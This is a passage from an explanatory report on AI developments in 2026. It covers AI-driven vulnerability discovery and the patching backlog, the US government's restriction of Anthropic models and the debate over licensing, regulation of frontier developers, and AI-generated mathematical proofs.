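Mozilla's comparison is the most informative of these because it involves two models and nearly the same program. Opus 4.6 also searched first, when the easier flaws were still there to find. But the comparison doesn't include how much computing or staff time each search used. Epoch AI, which reviewed the partners' own accounts, reports that Mozilla thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers but saw no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks estimated that AI had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, though it credited several companies'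 models, including OpenAI's.

### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads curl, had a very different experience. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. Someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 176,000 lines of code for him, and on 6 May sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated low in severity. The team classed three of the others as false positives and one as an ordinary bug with no effect on security, though Epoch AI counts all four as false positives.

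Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, attributed the short list to decades of careful work on the code. Other AI tools had also searched it first, and over the previous eight to ten months three of them had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was meaningfully better than those tools and called the excitement about it "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that this was only one program and that earlier tools had had easier bugs to find. He also thought AI tools in general were far better at finding bugs than traditional code analysers.

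Epoch AI concluded from the curl scan that earlier tools seemed to have found everything Mythos Preview could have found. A later curl release makes that less convincing. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the late June version fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. The security start-up AISLE had found six of the 18. So there were still plenty of flaws for the May scan to find, and it missed nearly all of them. The model may not have been good enough, or whoever ran the scan may not have let it search for long. Stenberg doesn't report how much computing the scan used.

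Anthropic did better in September, when an employee using its new scanning service for open-source projects reported a high-severity flaw in curl. The curl project had published only two others that serious since 2021. Stenberg's team thought a successful attack was unlikely but still brought its next release forward by two weeks. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced fixes for that flaw and 21 less serious ones.

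After curl formally joined the service, Anthropic sent it 45 more claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

### Better models or more money?

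By June, public records showed a sharp rise in software flaws. Epoch AI counted the high and critical vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations and found that the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these numbers to grow, since flaws are often recorded publicly some time after they are discovered.

The timing fits the release of Mythos Preview, but Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Organisations that had spent little on AI scanning could now do it for free and had a strong reason to. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search. AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

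Totals alone can't show how much of a rise in flaws found is due to better models and how much to more spending. Suppose a company spends $10,000 on scans with an old model and finds 20 flaws, then spends $50,000 the next year on a new model and finds 90. If the old model would have found 60 flaws with $50,000, the extra money tripled the count and the new model raised it by another 50%. If the old model would have found only 25, nearly all of the rise is due to the new model. The company never ran the old model with $50,000, so it can't know which is true.

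A controlled experiment would run both models on the same version of the same programs, with the same scaffold and the same budget in dollars. Dollars are a better unit than tokens because Mythos Preview costs much more per token than earlier models. Each search would have to start afresh, because otherwise the easy flaws found by the first model would already be fixed when the second model searched. Reviewers would check each report without knowing which model wrote it, and their time would count towards the budget. Repeating the experiment at several budgets would show whether the better model is also better value on a small budget.

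The programs should contain planted flaws as well as real ones, so that evaluators can measure how many each model missed. DARPA's final came fairly close to this design. All seven teams searched the same code, and each had $50,000 in credits from each of three AI companies. But the final compared the teams' complete systems, which could combine several models. CyberGym-E2E, the June benchmark in which agents must find flaws without a description, could supply some of the tasks.

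Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered. That advantage could still be very useful. If an engineer needs two hours to check each report and half the reports are correct, confirming each real flaw takes four hours on average, compared with a little over two hours if 90% are correct.

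The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, went further and rejected the idea that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. The curl scan supports his view, but Mozilla's comparison does not, and the budgets for both are unknown. He also complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not document in detail.

### Over 100,000 recorded flaws

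The number of flaws found and fixed kept rising through the autumn. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026). Linux kernel developers also patched over a thousand in one month. Richard Horne, head of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cited the Linux figure in November as a sign of how quickly AI was exposing old weaknesses, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

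The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, but only a small part of it visibly comes from Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 442 public vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. This count understates Glasswing's contribution because, as the German site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026), outsiders can measure only the flaws Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own products and quietly fixes it, Anthropic's public list doesn't include it. Many independent researchers were also using other AI tools by then. Stenberg writes that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent.

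These totals are a poor measure of danger. A record can describe a flaw that lets an attacker take over a server or one that hardly anyone could trigger. Stenberg finds that AI models often combine a program's options in ways that no real user would, then report the odd result as a vulnerability. curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, but it had begun to raise its standard for the lowest category, so the same reports would produce a smaller count today than in spring.

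### The repair bottleneck

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Anthropic used its models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws, and it publishes running totals of what happened to the findings. The May figures below come from a message on the Openwall mailing list (2026) and from Anthropic's update, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

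| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number reported and still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500, and most of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. Outside security firms check some of the possible flaws before reporting, reproducing each one and judging how serious it is, but by November they had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

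VulnCheck counted a third as many fixes. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which has one entry per flaw, and another 4,866 that were with maintainers but not marked as fixed. The total of 5,083 almost matches the other count of reported flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, brought VulnCheck's criticism to a wider audience.

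The most likely explanation is a delay in publication. Anthropic names the project in a ledger entry only after its disclosure period ends, so some patched flaws probably still appear there as merely reported. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger than in early September, while the dashboard total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. In September, Patrick Garrity (2026) had already noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger and the dashboard did not match, and he suspected poor record-keeping. By either count, maintainers had patched fewer than one in seven of the flaws reported to them.

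VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of the reviewed findings are genuine, because it includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and ones that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. A bug can be real without being a security problem. In curl's November batch, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real bug, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. Claude also gave higher severity ratings than the maintainers did. Garrity found that, of the flaws both had rated, Claude considered 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

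AI can also write repairs for flaws, but this has helped less than DARPA's results might suggest. In DARPA's final, the systems repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, taking 45 minutes on average. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex flaws in real software. Few of the repairs closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Some of the instructions deliberately gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, which made the task harder, but maintainers often receive such information too. Stenberg found that a few of Anthropic's suggested repairs were almost exactly right, but most of the others needed human work.

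Companies can fix flaws faster in code they own. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its Claude Security product had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over twenty times the number of patches it knew had come from its reports to open-source projects. Because the customers were repairing their own code, they didn't have to wait for volunteers to read a report, agree with it and publish a fix.

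For each report, curl's maintainers have to verify the claim, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. In May the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to recover. Since 26 October they have asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that outsiders can help assess the reports and fix the flaws. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before the fix is released, and says the project saw no way to avoid it.

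## Summer 2026: governments respond to the cyber results

The jump in AI hacking ability in spring 2026 changed US policy within two months. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, but on 2 June 2026 he signed a new one inviting AI companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide for almost three weeks. Trump cited no published evaluation in his order, and the department gave no reasons in the letter imposing the restrictions. Officials seem to have acted mainly on what Anthropic and its partners told them about Mythos Preview, and then on what Amazon told them about a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards.

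| Date | Step | Reason on record | Inferred or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview | The company's own tests | Critics suspected a publicity move |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on early access | None in the order, though an adviser had linked the plan to models like Mythos | How much lobbying weakened it |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None in the letter; Anthropic later pointed to a report by Amazon | The administration's feud with Anthropic; a group linked to China |
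| 22 June | Five Eyes agencies warn businesses | Expected progress in frontier models | Which tests or intelligence they relied on |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 | "Significant progress" in talks | What had changed |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a few partners | A government request | Fear of similar cyber risks |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the restrictions | Anthropic's commitments on security and cooperation | How much new safeguards mattered |
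| August | Officials finish the testing framework | A deadline in the June order | Where the threshold lies |

### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

Anthropic based its announcement of Mythos Preview on its own tests, and AISI published results later in April. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that the administration became interested in tighter rules after large companies with early access warned officials that the model could threaten critical infrastructure. These companies had presumably tried the model on their own software, but outsiders could not check their findings.

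On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would require new models to pass a safety process before public release, "just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) cites Mythos as an example of the models he meant. The order's text mentions no model, but his remarks are good evidence that Mythos prompted it. Other officials quickly played down the comparison with drug approval, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

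Politics then shaped the order more than test results did. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, attribute the cancellation to a call that morning from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement and help China catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed, and more than 60 of Trump's political allies had asked for mandatory testing. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's early access from a maximum of 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis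 by the lobbying firm BGR.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House order, sets out how the review should work. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified set of hacking tests. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

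This is a capability threshold in the strict sense, because a test result decides which models qualify. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls such a benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. But the NSA will face the same measurement problems that AISI had in spring. For instance, a model could fall below the threshold with a small token budget and exceed it with a larger one.

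### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. His letter, quoted in a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026), threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

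Both sides' accounts begin with Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The two sides disagree about how serious the weakness was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays Sacks's account of the government's case. In that account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort against something that could make "a cyber weapon" usable.

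Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the problem narrow and the response disproportionate. The company later tested eight other models, including small and older ones, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models it compared. The government's account came from Sacks and unnamed officials and included no test that outsiders could examine.

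The government's best defence is that nobody could know, three days after the release, how far the weakness extended. AISI had already found a broad way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, and Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find an equally broad way around Fable 5's one day. If officials believed the underlying model was uniquely dangerous, a small hole in its safeguards was a reason to worry about larger ones.

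Other possible motives have less evidence supporting them. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. That reasoning would justify restricting any model this capable, however good its safeguards. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

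Politics is a more plausible factor. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms prohibiting their use in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive. This shows hostility, but no document connects it to Lutnick's decision. The request to OpenAI two weeks later also counts against the idea that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic.

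### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were offline, the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint warning. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months. The signatories include Richard Horne of the NCSC and the head of the NSA's cyber security directorate.

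The agencies name no model and cite no test in the statement, so readers can't tell whether they relied on AISI's results, on classified tests or on intelligence about attackers. Their warning fits the public test results from that spring. They warn in particular that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use.

They advise organisations to patch faster, connect fewer systems to outside networks, deal with unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for break-ins. They acknowledge that none of this is new. Most organisations would benefit from these steps even if the forecast proved a year or two early, so the missing evidence matters less for this advice than for an order that takes a product off the market.

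The US directive had cut off defenders in allied countries. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union received an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days.

### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. A second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access, but the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Lutnick wrote that the talks had made significant progress and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

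OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a public launch, but announced that it was limiting the release at the government's request. OpenAI had shown officials the models' capabilities beforehand, so test results may have prompted the request, though this is an inference. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 broadly.

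Commerce lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Of the steps taken in June, this came closest to a decision based on a government test. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the case for a worldwide shutdown looks weak.

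### A threshold that nobody outside can read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the testing framework. On 4 August they went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but they did not plan to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There is therefore no public August definition of a "covered frontier model". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) lists the models covered, the thresholds and the trusted partners among the details still unknown. Only the procedure in the June order is public, under which the NSA's director decides which models are covered on the basis of a classified test.

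There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, as AISI does with its own. But AISI publishes its results, describes its methods and explains what its difficulty levels mean. The White House could publish the rules for choosing partners, and at least a general description of the threshold, without revealing the questions.

Secrecy also favours the companies that got a preview of the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers mostly didn't get one. A small developer can't tell whether its next model will need a review, while its largest competitors can plan for one.

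Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued federal agencies over the secrecy of the AI testing framework, according to a 3 September report (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government handed over 132 pages that month, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they revealed very little. The White House cyber office then withheld all 30 of its records on the framework, citing national security among other grounds (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

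### The argument over licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that the United States now licenses AI models without a law authorizing it, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step created such a system. But although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, within ten days the government had shut down Anthropic's two best models. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6. A company that has just seen this happen to a competitor is unlikely to treat the government's next request as optional. An analysis of the order on the legal forum Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without statutory authority.

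The White House rejects this description. An official told CNBC that it doesn't approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But the same report describes officials deciding which organisations get early access, which the companies used to decide themselves. In June the word "licensing" was also literally accurate, because Lutnick told Anthropic in his first letter to apply for an "individually-validated license". For the months since then, the claim depends on how companies expect the government to react if they refuse. If a company declined a review and released its model without any penalty, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

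In June, Commerce could rely on export control law, though Congress had written it for other purposes. Under that law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Commerce can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without public consultation, and has done so for advanced chips. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but doubts that it covers remote use. When someone abroad sends a question to Fable 5, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only the answer leaves the country. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

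Critics who accept the legal basis can still object to how Commerce used it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the department singled out a disfavoured company, published no criteria and offered less process than the voluntary framework did. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives an export lawyer's defence, which is that if a weakness might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later, because nobody can take the abilities back.

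Hoefer distinguishes two reasons a government might restrict a model. The model might give adversaries something they couldn't get elsewhere, or it might simply have a dangerous ability, whether or not other models have it too. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is a strong reply to the first reason but irrelevant to the second. However, the second reason would also apply to GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale throughout June. Without a published standard, nobody can tell which reason Commerce acted on.

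Many critics of the directive still thought some government check was overdue. Transformer argues that private companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society has to bear. On 10 June, two days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned on 26 May, 17 days before Lutnick's letter arrived, that a White House without an orderly process would overreach once a serious threat appeared. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that Mythos was a fairly easy case, because defenders needed only a few weeks' head start to patch their software. Vaccines and protective equipment against biological threats take far longer to prepare.

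Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a check delays the companies that take part. They also question whether CAISI could handle the work, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

One argument is that limits on American models send users to Chinese ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and advertised it as available across borders. No government can switch off such a model once people have downloaded it. They also report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024, and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

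Those figures show that an alternative was already available, but they are weak evidence of the directive's effect. The growth began well over a year before the directive, and price is an obvious explanation, since Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves describe the Chinese models as far cheaper. Z.ai must also have trained GLM-5.2 before 12 June, so the directive could have influenced only the timing and marketing of its release. The loss of trust is easier to document. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". A foreign bank or ministry might care more about losing a model for three weeks than about a modest difference in quality.

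### Rules that apply to every large developer

Several other rules apply to any company or model above a stated size, without anyone first having to decide that a particular model is dangerous. The details of New York's law below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those of Illinois's audits come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

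| Rule | What brings a developer or model under it | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Computing power used in training (over 10²⁶ operations), with the strictest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
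| Illinois's SB 315 | Status as a large frontier developer | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Computing power used in training (over 10²⁵ operations), or designation by the European Commission | Assess risks, test models against misuse, report serious incidents | Enforcement powers from August 2026 |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. It gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

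Of these systems, only the US framework relies mainly on a capability test to decide which models it covers. The others start with size and use capability tests later. California's law, for example, requires large developers to explain how they determine whether a model has abilities that could cause a catastrophe. The Commission can consider capabilities when it designates a model below the computing threshold.

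The size of a company or model is much easier to establish than a model's hacking ability. A company knows its revenue and can estimate, before training starts, the computing power a model will need. Neither figure requires a classified test or ten runs on a cyber range, and a court can check both. The thresholds still differ, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would meet the EU's but not California's.

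These measures track danger only loosely. A small company could build a model that is unusually good at hacking and stay below the revenue limit. Training compute also doesn't reflect later gains from a better scaffold or a larger token budget. A secret capability test avoids these problems in principle, but developers can't predict its result and outsiders can't check it.

The state laws mostly require disclosure and wouldn't have let a governor do what Lutnick did. The AI Act does let the Commission tell a provider to restrict or recall a model, through a procedure the law sets out in advance. That procedure is closer to the statutory process Anthropic says it wants.

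The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is instead using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices to investigate AI companies. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent such demands to people at other AI companies. The FTC's power has no threshold for capability or computing power, but a test result could still matter as evidence, for instance if a company had told customers that its safeguards were stronger than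 its own tests showed.

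## 2025 to 2026: from solving set problems to making discoveries

In the summer of 2026, AI models began to settle research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Until then, nearly every test of scientific ability had used questions with known answers.

A formal proof is the surest evidence that an open problem in mathematics has been solved, and most AI developers write theirs in a programming language called Lean. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking of proofs by hand. It can establish that a statement follows from the accepted rules of mathematics, but experts have to judge whether the statement is new or interesting. They also check proofs in ordinary prose by reading them, which can take months. In biology and chemistry, even a flawless argument isn't enough, because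 somebody has to make the molecule and test it.

### From contests to open problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath, from November 2024, was among the hardest mathematics tests at the time. Mathematicians wrote several hundred unpublished problems, some of which would take a specialist days to solve. Each problem has an answer that a program can check, such as a very large number. The best models at the time solved under 2% of the problems. FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a lucky shortcut. The mathematicians also already knew the solution to every problem.

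The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, requires full proofs. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system performed at silver-medal level, a result that Nature published in November 2025, according to the timeline of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days on some of them. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked from the problems' ordinary wording and within the contest's time limits. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. But contestants get about 90 minutes per problem and need only school-level mathematics, so a gold medal is modest evidence of research ability.

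Many of the first open problems that AI helped to solve came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of conjectures. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, got ChatGPT to prove one of them by a method no human had thought of. Experts urged caution about such results, since some of Erdős's problems are famous but others had hardly been tried. TechSpot notes that AI companies have also drawn criticism when their systems reproduced existing mathematical work. Lean can't detect such copying, because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

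According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a new internal model had resolved a far more famous problem, Navier–Stokes, by 21 September 2026, along with more than 100 other long-standing questions. OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August. Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. It asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. They apparently don't, since Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* describes the result as proof that the equations are "fundamentally flawed".

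### 372 sets of results on one day

On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger collection of results from its internal model. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. Each group can contain a main finding, supporting arguments and alternative proofs. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro.

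The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, picked out more than a dozen results, nearly any of which could have been the result of the year in its field. Among them were:

- A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the best known approximation method is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing.
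- A way to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps, down from about *n*^2.373.
- A proof that no computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.
- A faster Fourier transform, the calculation that breaks a signal into its frequencies. Its running time had stood at *n* log *n* since the 1960s.

The last of these has no practical value by itself. The new bound lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to roughly 0.9999999999999, which changes the total by less than a billionth for any data a computer could store. Theorists care because many had suspected the old bound was the best possible.

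OpenAI warned that some of the manuscripts might contain errors. It published Lean proofs for many of the results, including the Unique Games Conjecture, but not for all, so the collection can't count as 372 established theorems. Hardly anyone understood the proofs at first. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help", and compared one construction in it to alien craziness. People did later come to understand at least this result. Aaronson writes in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that Moshkovitz was due to give a two-hour technical talk on the new construction on 4 November, four weeks after the release.

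OpenAI had taken advice on how to publish from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine prominent researchers including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks companies to publish the prompts, time taken and cost for each result, to supply formal proofs where possible, and to pay for the work of understanding the results. OpenAI followed part of this advice. It released Lean files, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing used, and promised to fund workshops. But it put the results in its own repository, though AGMAI had asked for one that no AI company controls. It also went ahead despite the group's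 opening request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use.

The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the release altogether. In a statement the next day, AHM (2026) called it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and denied that it advanced the subject. The objection is mainly about what mathematics is for. If the aim is for people to understand why something is true, a correct proof that nobody can read accomplishes little until someone explains it. The objection doesn't weaken the release as evidence of what the model can do, because the Lean proofs are enough to show that.

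AGMAI also asked companies to report how many comparable problems their models had tried and failed to solve. Mathematicians rarely publish failures, and without them nobody can calculate a success rate. The October release is a partial exception, because OpenAI disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 research problems. If each of the 372 groups of manuscripts settles one problem, the success rate was about 9%. The rate would be lower if some proofs are wrong, and higher if some groups settle several problems. It also depends on how OpenAI chose the problems, since including many easy ones would raise it.

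The only evidence of the success rate behind an earlier batch of ten OpenAI solutions is a rumour. theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous user of the social network Mastodon, passed on a report that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of 2%. Even if that is right, the rise from 2% to 9% would be weak evidence of progress, because the two sets of problems may have differed greatly in difficulty.

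### Formal versions of known proofs

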